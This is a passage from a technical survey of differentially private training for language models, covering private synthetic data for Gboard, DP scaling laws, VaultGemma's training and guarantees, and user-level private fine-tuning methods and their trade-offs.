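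The formal guarantee is also very weak. At ε = 30, one example can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about ten trillion. The guarantee covers only single examples, not everything a developer wrote.

### Synthetic text guided by private data

The chats that Wu and colleagues generated use no privacy budget, but they rely on a public model's approximation of how people type. A small privately trained model can improve the selection of chats, because text that resembles real typing should get a higher probability from a keyboard model after private training than before it.

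Wu and colleagues used this comparison to select 19% of their synthetic text, which used no additional privacy budget because of the post-processing rule. A new model pretrained on the selected text reached 15.09% accuracy on US phones, up from 14.52%. In India, accuracy was 5.18% with the selection and 5.25% without it, so the method did not help there.

Google has applied the idea to Gboard's proofreading feature, which uses a model with billions of parameters. Its federated system could reliably train models of only about 10 million parameters. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing and Adapting Error Correction Data for Mobile Large Language Model Applications*, therefore left the large model out of private training and improved its data instead:

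1. A large model, Gemini Ultra, added grammatical errors to synthetic messages and then corrected them. The researchers discarded the roughly 40% of examples in which the correction did not restore the original.
2. A simulator added typing errors, which gave about 1.2 million pairs of faulty and correct sentences.
3. Two models of about 8 million parameters scored the correct sentences. One had learned only from web text, and the other had also trained on user text with ε below 10.
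4. A formula turned each pair of scores into a weight. The researchers fitted its three parameters to the live results of ten earlier proofreading models.

They then fine-tuned the proofreading model on the synthetic data, and again on a mix of older data and the highly weighted synthetic sentences. In live tests, the resulting model did 2.47% to 7.18% better than one trained only on the older data, on measures such as how often users accepted a correction.

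Much of this gain may come from the larger dataset. In a separate test, selecting sentences by weight raised the share of acceptable corrections from 69.2% to 70.5% on the older test data, but lowered it from 86.0% to 85.8% on the synthetic test data.

A generator fine-tuned with DP on private text, like those Çano and Habernal tested, can learn more directly from what people write. Google Research's *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* describes using text from such generators to build classifiers for safe content. Engineers can also use the synthetic text to choose training settings, a step that Gboard's published guarantees don't cover.

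*PrE-Text* (2024) creates private synthetic text from data on users' devices. In its experiments, this took one-ninth as many rounds as training a model on the devices and one-sixth as much computation per device in each round, but more work on the server. *Beyond billion-parameter burdens* (Wu, 2025) presents another method, for organizations without the resources to fine-tune a billion-parameter generator privately. The method matches the mix of topics in the synthetic text to that in the private data.

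Synthetic text has not replaced private training for Gboard's small models. Xu and Zhang (2025) report in *Synthetic and federated* that training on user data still improves these models significantly and remains critical for launching them.

### Whether the benefit carries over to sensitive data

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini argue in *Position* (2022) that common tests exaggerate the benefit of public pretraining because the "private" data in them closely resembles the public data. For example, all ten kinds of object in the CIFAR-10 image dataset also appear in ImageNet, a common pretraining dataset. CLIP, a model trained on web images, scores 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without using any CIFAR-10 training data, which counts as perfect privacy. Language tests have the same weakness when the public and private data both come from the web. Sensitive data such as medical records may resemble public data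 much less, so pretraining might help less.

Some evidence goes against this concern. Berrada and colleagues later found that privately fine-tuned models came close to the best non-private results on chest X-rays. Tramèr and colleagues accept this as evidence that pretraining can carry over to specialized data, but note that the work did not compare private fine-tuning with private training from scratch.

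Gboard is a more direct test for language because its private data is what people type. Pretraining on web pages still saved about 1,000 rounds there. The smaller gains from synthetic text in India, however, are consistent with the argument that the benefit depends on how closely the public and private text match. The JetBrains study was a favourable case because Mellum had specialized in public Kotlin code before it trained on private Kotlin code.

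Fine-tuning data that resembles the pretraining data may also leak more at the same ε. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned models at ε = 8 and ran a strong attack to identify the training examples. The attack's average AUC was 0.78 for text from the same sources as the pretraining data and 0.73 for less similar text. With LoRA, it was 0.71 and 0.64. The pattern reversed when they trained only the last layer, with 0.70 for similar text and 0.87 for less similar text, so the effect depends on the fine-tuning method.

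Tramèr and colleagues also point out that the largest pretrained models do not fit on phones, so people have to send their text to a company's servers to use a model that was supposed to protect their privacy. Gboard's small models avoid this problem by running on the phone, and synthetic data lets them benefit from a large model without sending it any user text.

### Whether public text is really public

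The main objection in *Position* is that people may not have intended their text on the web to be used for training language models. GPT-2 could complete a prompt with the real phone number of a man called Peter W., who had included it in a report to the government. The model was also trained on a transcript of a private group chat that someone had posted online, probably without the participants' knowledge.

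A company could fine-tune GPT-2 on customers' messages at ε = 0.1 and call the model private, but the model could still reveal Peter's number, because the guarantee would hold for the messages and not cover the pretraining data. Tramèr and colleagues worry that such cases would make people trust DP less, even where it covers all the data, as in a census.

Google's researchers respond partly by defining "public" narrowly. Wu and colleagues call large language models public because their training data does not include what Gboard users type on their phones, and treat the privacy of web data as a separate issue. Xu and Zhang add that Google uses filters for personal information and other safeguards at several stages. These measures can reduce the risk, but the formal guarantee still does not cover people whose text is in C4.

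Tramèr and colleagues suggest pretraining on carefully selected text or on data that people have agreed to share. Another option is to also use DP in pretraining, which would protect the web text. If the guarantee covers only single sentences, engineers would first have to remove repeated copies of sensitive details.

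## Privacy, data and compute in models trained privately from scratch

When developers use differential privacy from the first training step, the model has to learn everything, even spelling and grammar, from noisy updates. Developers can reduce the noise by accepting a larger privacy budget, collecting data from more people, or using larger batches, which take more computing power. McKenna and colleagues measured how much each helps and fitted a scaling law to the results, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and how it is trained.

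### Separating training from privacy accounting

Training a model for every combination of ε, population, model size, batch size and number of steps would take too many runs. *TAN Without a Burn* (Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles, 2023) describes a way to avoid this for image models. The privacy budget affects training only through the amount of noise, so researchers can train at a few noise levels and calculate afterwards which budgets each level would satisfy. This cut the compute needed to search for good training settings by a factor of more than 100. At ε = 8, the resulting settings beat the previous best accuracy on ImageNet by nine percentage points.

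McKenna and colleagues did the same for language in four steps:

1. They trained BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters for up to 128,000 steps, without noise and at 18 levels of noise per participant, from r = 2⁻²³ (about 10⁻⁷) to 2⁻⁶ (about 0.016). They recorded the loss every 100 steps.
2. They smoothed the measurements so that loss always rose with noise and fell with more steps. To predict longer runs, they fitted the curve L = E + A/T^α to each run.
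3. They interpolated between the measurements, which gave a function L(M, T, r) that predicts the loss for any model size M, number of steps T and noise per participant r within the tested range.
4. For a given compute budget, they listed the combinations of model size, steps and batch size that would use it up. Accounting software calculated r for each combination at the chosen ε and N, and the fitted function then showed which combination had the lowest loss.

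They measured compute in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations, with the usual approximation

compute = 6 · M · m · S · T,

where m is the batch size and S is the length of a sequence, here 512 tokens. Each person contributes one sequence, and δ is 10⁻⁸.

McKenna and colleagues also tried adding a noise term to a standard scaling formula, but the formula fitted badly when noise was high. On logarithmic scales, loss follows an S-shaped curve as noise rises, which a simple power of r can't match.

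### Smaller models trained on more text

Without differential privacy, a common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. McKenna and colleagues found that for ε between 1 and 10, the best ratio was usually between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, and higher with very large compute budgets. A token counts again each time the model trains on it.

At a fixed compute budget, a higher ratio means a smaller model. If R is the number of tokens per parameter, compute is 6M²R, so

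M = √(compute / 6R).

With 10²² FLOPs and R = 20 tokens per parameter, the best model without DP has about 9 billion parameters. Under DP, the best size for the same compute is only about 100 million parameters, or roughly 170,000 tokens per parameter.

Small models suit private training because they leave more of the compute budget for larger batches. Larger batches reduce the noise per participant, while extra parameters only make the noise vector longer.

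Even with a very loose privacy budget of ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful formal protection, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like the ratio at ε = 1 than like the one without privacy. One reason is that noise falls slowly as ε rises. By the textbook conversion, going from ε = 1 to ε = 1,000 reduces the noise needed by a factor of about 240 if everyone takes part in every step, and by less with random sampling. The remaining noise still makes large batches worthwhile.

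Settings chosen for ordinary training can therefore waste a lot of compute. McKenna and colleagues compared three fixed designs that each use 10¹⁹ FLOPs on data from 10 million people:

- 335 million parameters, with batches of 1,295 for 7,500 steps;
- 41 million parameters, with batches of 15,879 for 5,000 steps;
- 4.5 million parameters, with batches of 283,061 for 2,500 steps.

The largest model is close to the one you would choose using non-private scaling laws, but it did very badly at most privacy budgets. By choosing the settings for each budget separately, the researchers could match the best of the three designs with a fifth of the compute. Many combinations of settings came within 1% of the lowest loss, so the exact choice matters less than it might seem from these comparisons. Among these combinations, a smaller model is usually preferable because it takes less compute to run.

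### When more compute stops helping

Without privacy, more compute keeps reducing the loss even at very large scales, but with DP the loss levels off at what McKenna and colleagues call the critical compute budget, which depends on ε and N. The table gives some of their estimates of this budget and the best settings for each. The number of passes is calculated from the other columns.

| People | ε | FLOPs | Parameters | Steps | Batch size | Passes over the data | Loss |
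|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁵ | 64 | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | 20 million | 6,300 | 19,000 | 1,200 | 4.63 |
| 10⁶ | 1 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 million | 2,500 | 8,200 | 21 | 5.89 |
| 10⁶ | 4 | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 19 million | 6,500 | 23,000 | 150 | 4.62 |
| 10⁶ | 64 | 3.2 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 12,000 | 190,000 | 2,300 | 2.82 |
| 10⁷ | 1 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million | 9,600 | 78,000 | 75 | 3.73 |
| 10⁷ | 4 | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 11,000 | 220,000 | 240 | 2.81 |
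| 10⁷ | 64 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 | 4,300 | 1.66 |
| 10⁸ | 1 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 130 million | 58,000 | 220,000 | 130 | 2.26 |
| 10⁸ | 4 | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 49,000 | 880,000 | 430 | 1.66 |
| 10⁹ | 1 | 8.5 × 10²² | 330 million | 94,000 | 880,000 | 83 | 1.36 |

A model with a loss of 2.26 typically gives the correct hidden token a probability of about 10%. At a loss of 5.89, the probability is about 0.3%.

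McKenna and colleagues give two different figures for the compute and model size needed to reach the best loss with 100 million people and ε = 1. They give at least about 10²⁰ FLOPs and 114 million parameters in their main discussion, but 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs and 130 million parameters in their table. The loss levels off gradually, so the lower figure may mark the point where further gains become small.

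The table also shows that a developer can offer a far stronger privacy guarantee at nearly the same quality by training on more people's data. In all three pairs, ten times as many people at ε = 4 give almost exactly the same loss as the original population at ε = 64. This fits the earlier formula for noise under random sampling, in which r is proportional to 1/(N√ρ). Raising ε from 4 to 64 multiplies √ρ by about 11, so it lowers r about as much as multiplying N by 10.

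### Why the budgets have to grow together

McKenna and colleagues also calculated how r changes when ε, N or the batch size doubles, with the number of steps fixed at 16,000. Raising only one of them brought smaller and smaller reductions in noise, because they reduce it in different ways. A larger batch divides the noise among more participants, while a larger population or ε allows a smaller noise multiplier z.

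At α = 2, the privacy loss from one step under Poisson sampling is approximately q²(e^(1/z²) − 1). This formula shows where each route stops working, and the next table uses it to calculate how far the noise per participant falls at a fixed privacy budget.

| Change | Starting from z = 5 | Starting from z = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the people | 49% less | 18% less |
| Twice the batch size | 1% less | 33% less |
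| Both | 50% less | 50% less |

At z = 5, individual contributions are well hidden, and a larger batch barely helps because each person then takes part more often, which requires a larger z and cancels the benefit. Having more people would help a great deal.

At a noise multiplier of z = 0.6, an outsider can often detect a person's contribution. Adding users makes each person's participation rarer, but this allows only a small reduction in z, because the privacy loss per step rises very steeply as z falls. At this noise level, increasing the batch size helps more than adding users.

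Doubling both the number of users N and the batch size m leaves each person's chance of selection unchanged, so the same noise multiplier z gives the same guarantee and r = z/m falls by half. Raising ε and the batch size together has a similar effect, because the larger privacy budget allows each person to be selected more often. Raising ε and N together is less useful because both only allow a smaller z, so with a fixed batch size further increases eventually stop helping.

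The switch between the two situations happens at around z = 1. For 100 million people, ε = 1 and 58,000 steps, this means a batch size of roughly 70,000. The best batch size at the critical compute budget was 220,000, about three times as large, and increasing it further would hardly reduce the noise.

When the number of passes over the data is fixed, doubling the batch size halves the number of steps. *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning* (2025) studied this case for pretrained models adapted to a new task. The usual advice, to choose the smallest batch at which the noise in each step is close to its minimum, did not work in this setting. The noise accumulated over the whole run was a better guide, provided that enough steps remained for the model to learn.

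### Limits of the scaling law

The estimates come from one family of models, trained on one dataset of about 3.3 billion words to fill in masked words rather than predict the next word. The experiments used independent noise, and correlated noise could change the best settings.

All the main runs used batches of 1,024, while the recommended batches are often a hundred times larger. The scaling law therefore relies on the assumption that batch size matters only through r. In the tests described earlier, this assumption held best for large batches.

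A more serious problem is that none of the training runs completed a full pass over its data, while the best settings under the scaling law involve dozens or thousands of passes. A model that trains on the same 512 tokens 1,000 times will probably learn less than one that gets new text each time. McKenna and colleagues say that their results best fit user-level privacy with a fixed number of people who each have unlimited text. If each person contributes only one sequence, the predicted losses are probably too low.

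The predictions at the top of the range are also uncertain. With data from a billion people, raising ε from 4 to 64 reduced the predicted loss only from 1.23 to 1.20, and the best model always had about 330 million parameters. These figures may reflect the limits of the experiments more than a real limit on private training.

A separate experiment supports the advice on batch size. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best batch size for an image model and a 30-million-parameter GPT model was 10 to 100 times larger with DP than without it.

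### Training VaultGemma

Google used these results to plan VaultGemma, the one-billion-parameter model it released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* (2025), the technical report by Google's VaultGemma Team, describes three changes to the method. The team trained seven models with different learning rates for each model size and noise level, then fitted a curve to find the best rate. It also used separate runs of five different lengths instead of measuring partway through long runs, which had made short runs look worse than they were. Finally, it used the fitted curves to estimate losses for many more run lengths before building the scaling law.

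VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. The noise multiplier was 0.614, so the noise per participant was

r = 0.614 / 517,989 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁶.

That is about 900 times lower than in the Gboard models. VaultGemma has about 400 times as many parameters as a small Gboard model, which makes its noise vector about 20 times longer at the same r. Even so, its noise in each step is about 0.04 clip norms long, compared with 1.7 for the Gboard model. The signal may be short too, because gradients from unrelated texts partly cancel when averaged.

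This low noise required a lot of computation. Training processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or 53,000 per parameter. That is about 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs by the standard approximation. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter for non-private training, the same compute would train a model with roughly 50 billion parameters.

VaultGemma was trained on the 13-trillion-token mixture that Google had used for Gemma 2, enough for about 12.7 billion sequences. With so much data and a noise multiplier of only 0.614, a larger batch reduces noise more than extra data does. Sinha and McKenna (2025), in an announcement also titled *VaultGemma*, explain that the team used the scaling law to divide its compute between batch size, steps and sequence length. Shorter sequences let the team fit more into each batch, but they also limit how much context the model can learn to use and how much text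 the guarantee protects.

The team used Poisson sampling with a fixed maximum batch size. Each of its 2,048 TPU chips processed four sequences at a time, 64 times per step, for a maximum of 524,288 sequences. This maximum is about nine standard deviations above the average batch size, so the software almost never had to discard a sequence, and padding took up less than 2% of each batch.

The final loss was within 1% of the prediction. This is good evidence that the method works for a next-word model on much more varied data than BERT's, although it tests only one set of training choices.

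### VaultGemma's benchmark scores

The table compares VaultGemma with two non-private models, Gemma 3 (1B) and GPT-2 XL from 2019. ARC-E, HellaSwag and Social IQA are multiple-choice benchmarks. ARC-E covers easy school science, HellaSwag involves choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, and Social IQA covers everyday social situations. TriviaQA consists of general knowledge questions without answer choices.

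| Test | VaultGemma (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) | GPT-2 (1.5B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Social IQA | 46.2% | 49.3% | – |
| TriviaQA | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Random guessing would score about 25% on ARC-E and HellaSwag and 33% on Social IQA. VaultGemma's margin above guessing is about 80% of Gemma 3's on Social IQA, 58% on ARC-E and 39% on HellaSwag. On TriviaQA, where guessing would score close to zero, it is 28%. The low TriviaQA figure fits the earlier finding that private training loses rare patterns first, since many trivia answers depend on facts that few texts mention.

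Sinha and McKenna conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years ago. But the comparison with GPT-2 is mixed, since VaultGemma does much better on trivia, about the same on science questions, and clearly worse on HellaSwag. VaultGemma also had the advantage of newer data and methods, so privacy reduces quality by more than its similar performance to an older model suggests.

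Ramesh and colleagues found a smaller gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 2 (2B) on ordinary Wikipedia topics than on the AI and science articles described earlier. When the models wrote articles on 250 randomly chosen topics, Wikipedia supported 22.0% of VaultGemma's claims, 28.7% of Gemma 2's and 17.6% of GPT-2 XL's.

Their work also shows why a scaling law for loss doesn't fully capture quality. On the science articles, the privately fine-tuned version of GPT-J often predicted the text better than the non-private version, but the articles it generated contained fewer correct claims. A developer who chooses settings only by predicted loss could miss such a decline in accuracy.

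### What sequence-level protection leaves out

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. If a private fact appears in only one sequence, the model's answers should be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. Sinha and McKenna point out that VaultGemma can generally reproduce a fact that appears in many sequences.

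The software splits long documents into several sequences and packs short ones together, so a sequence does not correspond to a document, let alone to a person. A 10,000-token article about one person would fill about ten sequences, each with its own guarantee. The same person may also appear on other web pages.

Repeated documents weaken the protection too. The team sampled better sources more often, so a document could appear up to seven times in the training data, though most appeared fewer than three times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. The general rule for groups gives seven copies together a guarantee of only ε = 14 with δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which allows the probability of an outcome to change by a factor of about 1.2 million. A calculation designed for this training run might give a better bound.

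The VaultGemma Team detected no memorization in a random sample of training text. Diwan, Wang and Alabi later got VaultGemma to complete 7.6% of a set of passages that occur at least five times in a public text collection (*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*).

At about one divided by the number of sequences, δ is looser than usually advised, though the practical risk is probably small with Gaussian noise. The guarantee also does not cover the tokenizer, which Google built without DP for earlier models.

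Sinha and McKenna say user-level privacy would be a better choice where developers can tell which data belongs to which user. That is difficult for web text, which often has no reliable record of who wrote it and may describe people other than the author.

### Obstacles to larger private models

VaultGemma still appears to be the largest released language model trained entirely with DP. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software Google used, reports that the company has privately fine-tuned models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines. For private pretraining, it mentions only VaultGemma. In *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, a June 2026 talk mainly about fine-tuning on company data, Sinha presented VaultGemma as proof that DP works at production scale.

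Noise becomes stronger relative to the signal as a model's layers get wider, which is one obstacle to training larger models. In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) explain this by comparing the greatest effect that gradients and noise can each have on any input when added to a weight matrix. Gradients act mainly in a few directions, and clipping limits their effect at any width. Noise acts in every direction, and its greatest effect grows with the square root of the width.

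Making every layer four times as wide doubles the noise relative to the signal. To restore the original ratio, developers would need to halve the noise per participant. If they did this by doubling the batch, each step would take about 32 times as much compute, because the batch would be twice as large and most of the weight matrices would be 16 times as large.

The same effect makes it harder to choose a learning rate. Without privacy, developers can tune the learning rate on a small model and use a known rule to adjust it for a larger one. Wang and colleagues show that the rule fails when noise dominates, because no learning rate can correct the ratio of noise to signal. They instead match that ratio in every layer of the small model before tuning. In tests that included GPT-2 models, the resulting learning rates did at least as well as rates tuned separately for each size.

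Better optimizers might also help, but results at small scale may not carry over. Gaponov and colleagues tested Muon, a recent optimizer that evens out the strength of each update across its main directions. In their GPT model, Muon was best at every batch size without privacy. With DP, it was best only for small batches. Adam did better near the optimal batch size, and Scion, a related optimizer, did better for very large batches.

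Getting enough data would be another obstacle if the privacy guarantee had to cover people. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, at ε of about 10 and with about 10²³ FLOPs. VaultGemma reached ε = 2 with similar compute because its guarantee covered sequences instead of people, which gave it more than ten times as many privacy units.

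## Fine-tuning when each user contributes many texts

The emails or chats that a company uses for fine-tuning usually have a known author, unlike VaultGemma's web text, so the company can protect everything a person wrote. Each person is then one privacy unit, and there may be hundreds of times fewer people than texts.

Two studies tested fine-tuning on data in which each user contributes many texts. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used emails from the energy company Enron and summaries of books. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) used StackOverflow posts and CC-News, a collection of news articles.

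| Dataset | Texts | Privacy units | Average texts per unit | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackOverflow | 135.8 million | 342,477 users | 397 | about 128 |
| CC-News | 708,241 | 8,759 websites | 81 | about 16 |
| Enron | 240,173 | about 18,000 senders | 13 | 2 |
| BookSum | 9,600 | about 184 books | 52 | 28.5 |

Under random sampling, the noise per participant is proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of participants. Protecting StackOverflow users instead of single posts therefore takes about 400 times as much noise, even if everyone posts equally often.

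Protecting only individual texts gives the weakest protection to the people who contribute the most. *User Inference Attacks on LLMs* describes attacks that detect whether a person's texts were in the fine-tuning data. People who contributed a lot of text, or whose text was unusual, were the easiest to detect.

### Sampling texts or sampling users

In a data centre, engineers can build a user-level guarantee in two ways. Text sampling stays close to ordinary DP-SGD:

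1. Keep at most G texts from each user and discard the rest.
2. In each round, include each remaining text independently with probability p.
3. Clip each text's gradient to length C, sum the gradients and add noise.

All G of a user's texts could land in the same round, so the sensitivity is GC. This is very unlikely when p is small, and an average of Gp land in each round. Earlier work ignored this and applied the general rule for groups to the example-level guarantee, which can make ε grow exponentially with G. Charles and colleagues calculated the exact guarantee by treating the number of a user's texts in each round as random, and ε then grew roughly in proportion to G in their examples.

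User sampling treats people as the participants:

1. In each round, include each user independently with probability q.
2. Average the gradients of up to K texts from each chosen user.
3. Clip each user's average to length C, sum the averages and add noise.

Here the sensitivity is C, however many texts a person has. Federated learning uses the same procedure but cannot choose the users at random.

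To compare the methods, suppose 1,000 users have 50 texts each, and training runs for 1,000 rounds of 800 texts with ρ = 0.05 (ε of about 1.7 at δ = 10⁻⁶). Every text's gradient has length 10, and the clip norm is the smallest that leaves the updates unchanged. The table uses the rule for large noise, and its last column gives the standard deviation of the noise in each parameter of the averaged update.

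| Method | Protects | Chosen per round | z | Clip norm | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text sampling | one text | 800 texts | 1.6 | 10 | 0.02 |
| Text sampling, G = 50 | one user | 800 texts | 80 | 10 | 1.0 |
| User sampling, K = 8, unrelated gradients | one user | 100 users | 10 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| User sampling, K = 8, identical gradients | one user | 100 users | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |

With text sampling, protecting users takes 50 times as much noise as protecting texts. User sampling can avoid part of this increase if each person's texts are varied. Eight gradients of length 10 in unrelated directions partly cancel, so their average has a length of about 10/√8, or 3.5, and a lower clip norm is enough. If all eight point the same way, averaging does not shorten them and user sampling loses this advantage.

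Text sampling may need slightly less noise than user sampling when a person's gradients all point in the same direction, because it spreads the person's influence over many rounds instead of concentrating it in a few. One large contribution weakens the privacy guarantee more than several small ones with the same total. Charles and colleagues proved a version of this for Rényi divergence and conjectured that it also holds for (ε, δ)-DP.

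### Results on emails and book summaries

Chua and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (125 million parameters) using LoRA adapters. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among, so lower is better. The private rows below show the best result they report for each method in their direct comparison. The last row shows training without DP on ten texts per unit.

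| ε | Enron, text sampling | Enron, user sampling | BookSum, text sampling | BookSum, user sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.28 | 35.08 | 27.50 | 27.43 |
| 1 | 33.50 | 33.36 | 27.41 | 27.29 |
| 3 | 31.01 | 30.98 | 27.17 | 27.15 |
| 8 | 28.51 | 28.32 | 27.00 | 27.02 |
| No DP | 19.53 | 18.64 | 25.62 | 24.12 |

User sampling gave lower perplexity in seven of the eight private comparisons, but never by more than 0.2. On Enron, the gap in perplexity between ε = 8 and no privacy was about 9 or 10. On BookSum, raising ε from 0.5 to 8 improved perplexity by only about half a point, probably because 184 books are too few for a model to learn much from privately.

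User sampling's advantage at ε = 8 on Enron is doubtful. In a separate test, text sampling reached 28.23 when it kept each sender's ten longest emails, better than the 28.32 for user sampling. The software also repeated emails from anyone with fewer texts than the cap. At least half of the senders had no more than two emails, so with a cap of 10 it used each of their emails at least five times, which may have put text sampling at a disadvantage.

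The choice of texts mattered more than the choice of method. With user sampling at ε = 1, perplexity on Enron was 35.68 using each sender's shortest emails and 34.01 using random chunks. Each chunk was a random stretch of all the sender's emails joined together, so the text could differ in every round.

Chua and colleagues also examined a method by Hilal Asi and Daogao Liu that has the best theoretical guarantees. It adds less noise when most users' average gradients lie close together. It would have beaten ordinary user sampling only if the gradients were within about a tenth of the clip norm of each other, but they were about one clip norm apart. In *Faster Algorithms for User-Level Private Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Lowy, Liu and Asi (2024) make a related criticism of earlier theoretical methods, some of which need far more users as the number of parameters grows.

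### Results with more users and more computation

Charles and colleagues fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter model and gave both methods the same number of texts per round (1,024, 4,096 or 16,384). They had pretrained the model on C4 after removing pages that overlapped with the fine-tuning data, so that it would not already have been trained on the "private" text.

On StackOverflow, user sampling did at least as well as text sampling at every ε from 1 to 64. Its advantage was largest when ε was small and the rounds were large. On CC-News, user sampling did better in many settings but not all. On both datasets, models fine-tuned with either method did better than the pretrained model.

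The CC-News guarantees are hypothetical because the researchers calculated ε as if the dataset had ten times as many websites as it does. They repeated the calculation with the real number and with a hundred times that number. User sampling benefited more than text sampling from extra computation but less from extra users. A developer with few users and plenty of computing power therefore has the strongest reason to sample users.

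Accounts differ on how well user sampling performed on CC-News under strict privacy budgets. The 2024 paper reports that it did especially well when ε was small, but Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, name strict privacy and low computation as the exceptions where it did not perform best. The StackOverflow results support the 2024 account, as do the small differences on Enron.

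Both 2024 studies shuffled their data but calculated ε as if they had used Poisson sampling, so their ε values are useful for comparing the methods but not as privacy guarantees for real users.

### Choosing the cap

Under text sampling, lowering the cap on texts per user reduces noise but discards data. If the cap is G and n texts remain after capping, one user can supply up to G/n of them. By the rule for large noise, the noise in the averaged update is proportional to this share. Training therefore requires as much noise as it would with n/G equally active users.

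For example, suppose 900 users have 2 texts each and 100 users have 200 each.

| Cap | Texts kept | Share of all texts | Equivalent number of users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,000 | 9% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2,800 | 13% | 280 |
| 50 | 6,800 | 31% | 136 |
| 200 | 21,800 | 100% | 109 |

Keeping every text gives the model about 11 times as much text as a cap of two texts per user, but also about 9 times as much noise. One of the 18,000 senders in the Enron data sent 5,049 emails, so without a cap the data would be equivalent to only about 48 senders.

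The best cap also depends on the privacy budget. The next table shows perplexity on Enron with text sampling and randomly chosen emails.

| ε | Cap of 2 | Cap of 5 | Cap of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.67 | 34.26 | 35.23 |
| 3 | 32.01 | 30.92 | 31.45 |
| 8 | 30.13 | 28.74 | 28.51 |
| No DP | 23.00 | 19.88 | 19.53 |

A cap of 5 texts per user worked best at ε = 1 and ε = 3, while a cap of 10 worked best at ε = 8, where the benefit of more varied text outweighed the added noise.

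Trying many caps takes a lot of computation for a large model, so Charles and colleagues recommend setting the cap to the median number of texts per user. This worked well on StackOverflow and CC-News across different values of ε and amounts of computation. But on Enron, where the median is 2, a cap of 2 did worse than a cap of 5 at every ε. The median is therefore a reasonable starting point, but it isn't always the best cap. Engineers also have to calculate it privately, since it comes from user data.

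User sampling does not need to discard texts permanently, because it can pick different ones each time it chooses a person. However, with a fixed number of texts per round, taking more from each user leaves room for fewer users. Charles and colleagues start with small values of both and repeatedly double whichever reduces the noise more:

- Doubling the texts per user, K, shortens the average gradient. They estimate by how much from a sample of users, using the pretrained model.
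- Doubling the users per round, M, reduces the noise per participant. Accounting software gives the exact reduction.

On StackOverflow at ε = 4, it was best to increase the number of users per round to 512 before taking more than one text from each. The best number of texts per user (K) was always at least ten times smaller than the number of users per round (M). Earlier federated experiments had used 256 texts from each of 1,000 users, because contacting more phones is slow. In a data centre, 64 texts from each of 4,096 users gave a lower loss for about the same computation.

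### Texts that belong to several people

The Enron experiment treated each email as belonging only to its sender. If Alice writes to Bob, "I hope your recovery from surgery is going well", the guarantee protects Alice's emails but not Bob's medical history, because several colleagues might mention the surgery, and hiding any one sender's emails would leave the other senders' emails in the training data.

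Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025), in *It's My Data Too*, extend the guarantee to everyone connected with a text. Each text xᵢ has a set of people eᵢ, such as the sender and recipients of an email or the authors of a paper. Two datasets are neighbours if

- they have the same sets eᵢ, and
- for some person u, xᵢ is the same in both datasets whenever u is not in eᵢ.

All the texts connected with u may differ in any way. For Bob, this means the trained model would be nearly the same if someone replaced the text of every email he had sent or received.

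This guarantee, called fixed-graph or multi-attribution DP, protects what the emails contain but not the record of who wrote to whom. A stronger version would compare the data with and without Bob and all his emails. Ganesh and colleagues say known methods for this are too slow even for modest models. They think practical attacks exploiting the difference between the two guarantees are unlikely, but leave the question open.

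User sampling does not work in the usual way when users share texts. If Alice and Bob email each other, both of their average gradients include those emails, so changing Bob's texts also changes Alice's average. Text sampling still works as long as no person is connected with more than k of the selected texts.

Choosing those texts is harder than before because each one counts towards several people's caps. An email to 500 people counts towards the cap of every recipient. Finding the largest selection is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. As a shortcut, Ganesh and colleagues sort the texts by the number of people connected with each, starting with the fewest, and add each text unless one of those people has already reached the cap.

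They tested this on abstracts from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, and counted every author as a user. From about 1.7 million training papers, the shortcut kept 370,019 with a cap of 2 and 475,831 with a cap of 3. An exact search kept only about 1.3% more. Most of the loss comes from the cap itself, which discards almost four fifths of the papers when set to 2.

Repeating some papers can reduce the noise. If every author of a paper is still below the cap, the software can add a second copy. With a cap of 2, this raised the total number of papers, including copies, from 370,019 to 442,902, which by the n/G rule means about 16% less noise. Repetition lowered the loss at every ε and cap tested, although it added no new text. In a synthetic classification task, it helped only when ε was below about 1 or 2.

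The shortcut also favours papers with few authors. Ganesh and colleagues compared its selection with a random set of the same size, chosen without the cap, and trained on both with the same noise. The random set gave a noticeably lower loss, about the same improvement as raising ε by a factor of 1.4 or more. Papers with many authors were at least as useful for training as those with few, but they are the hardest to fit under the cap.

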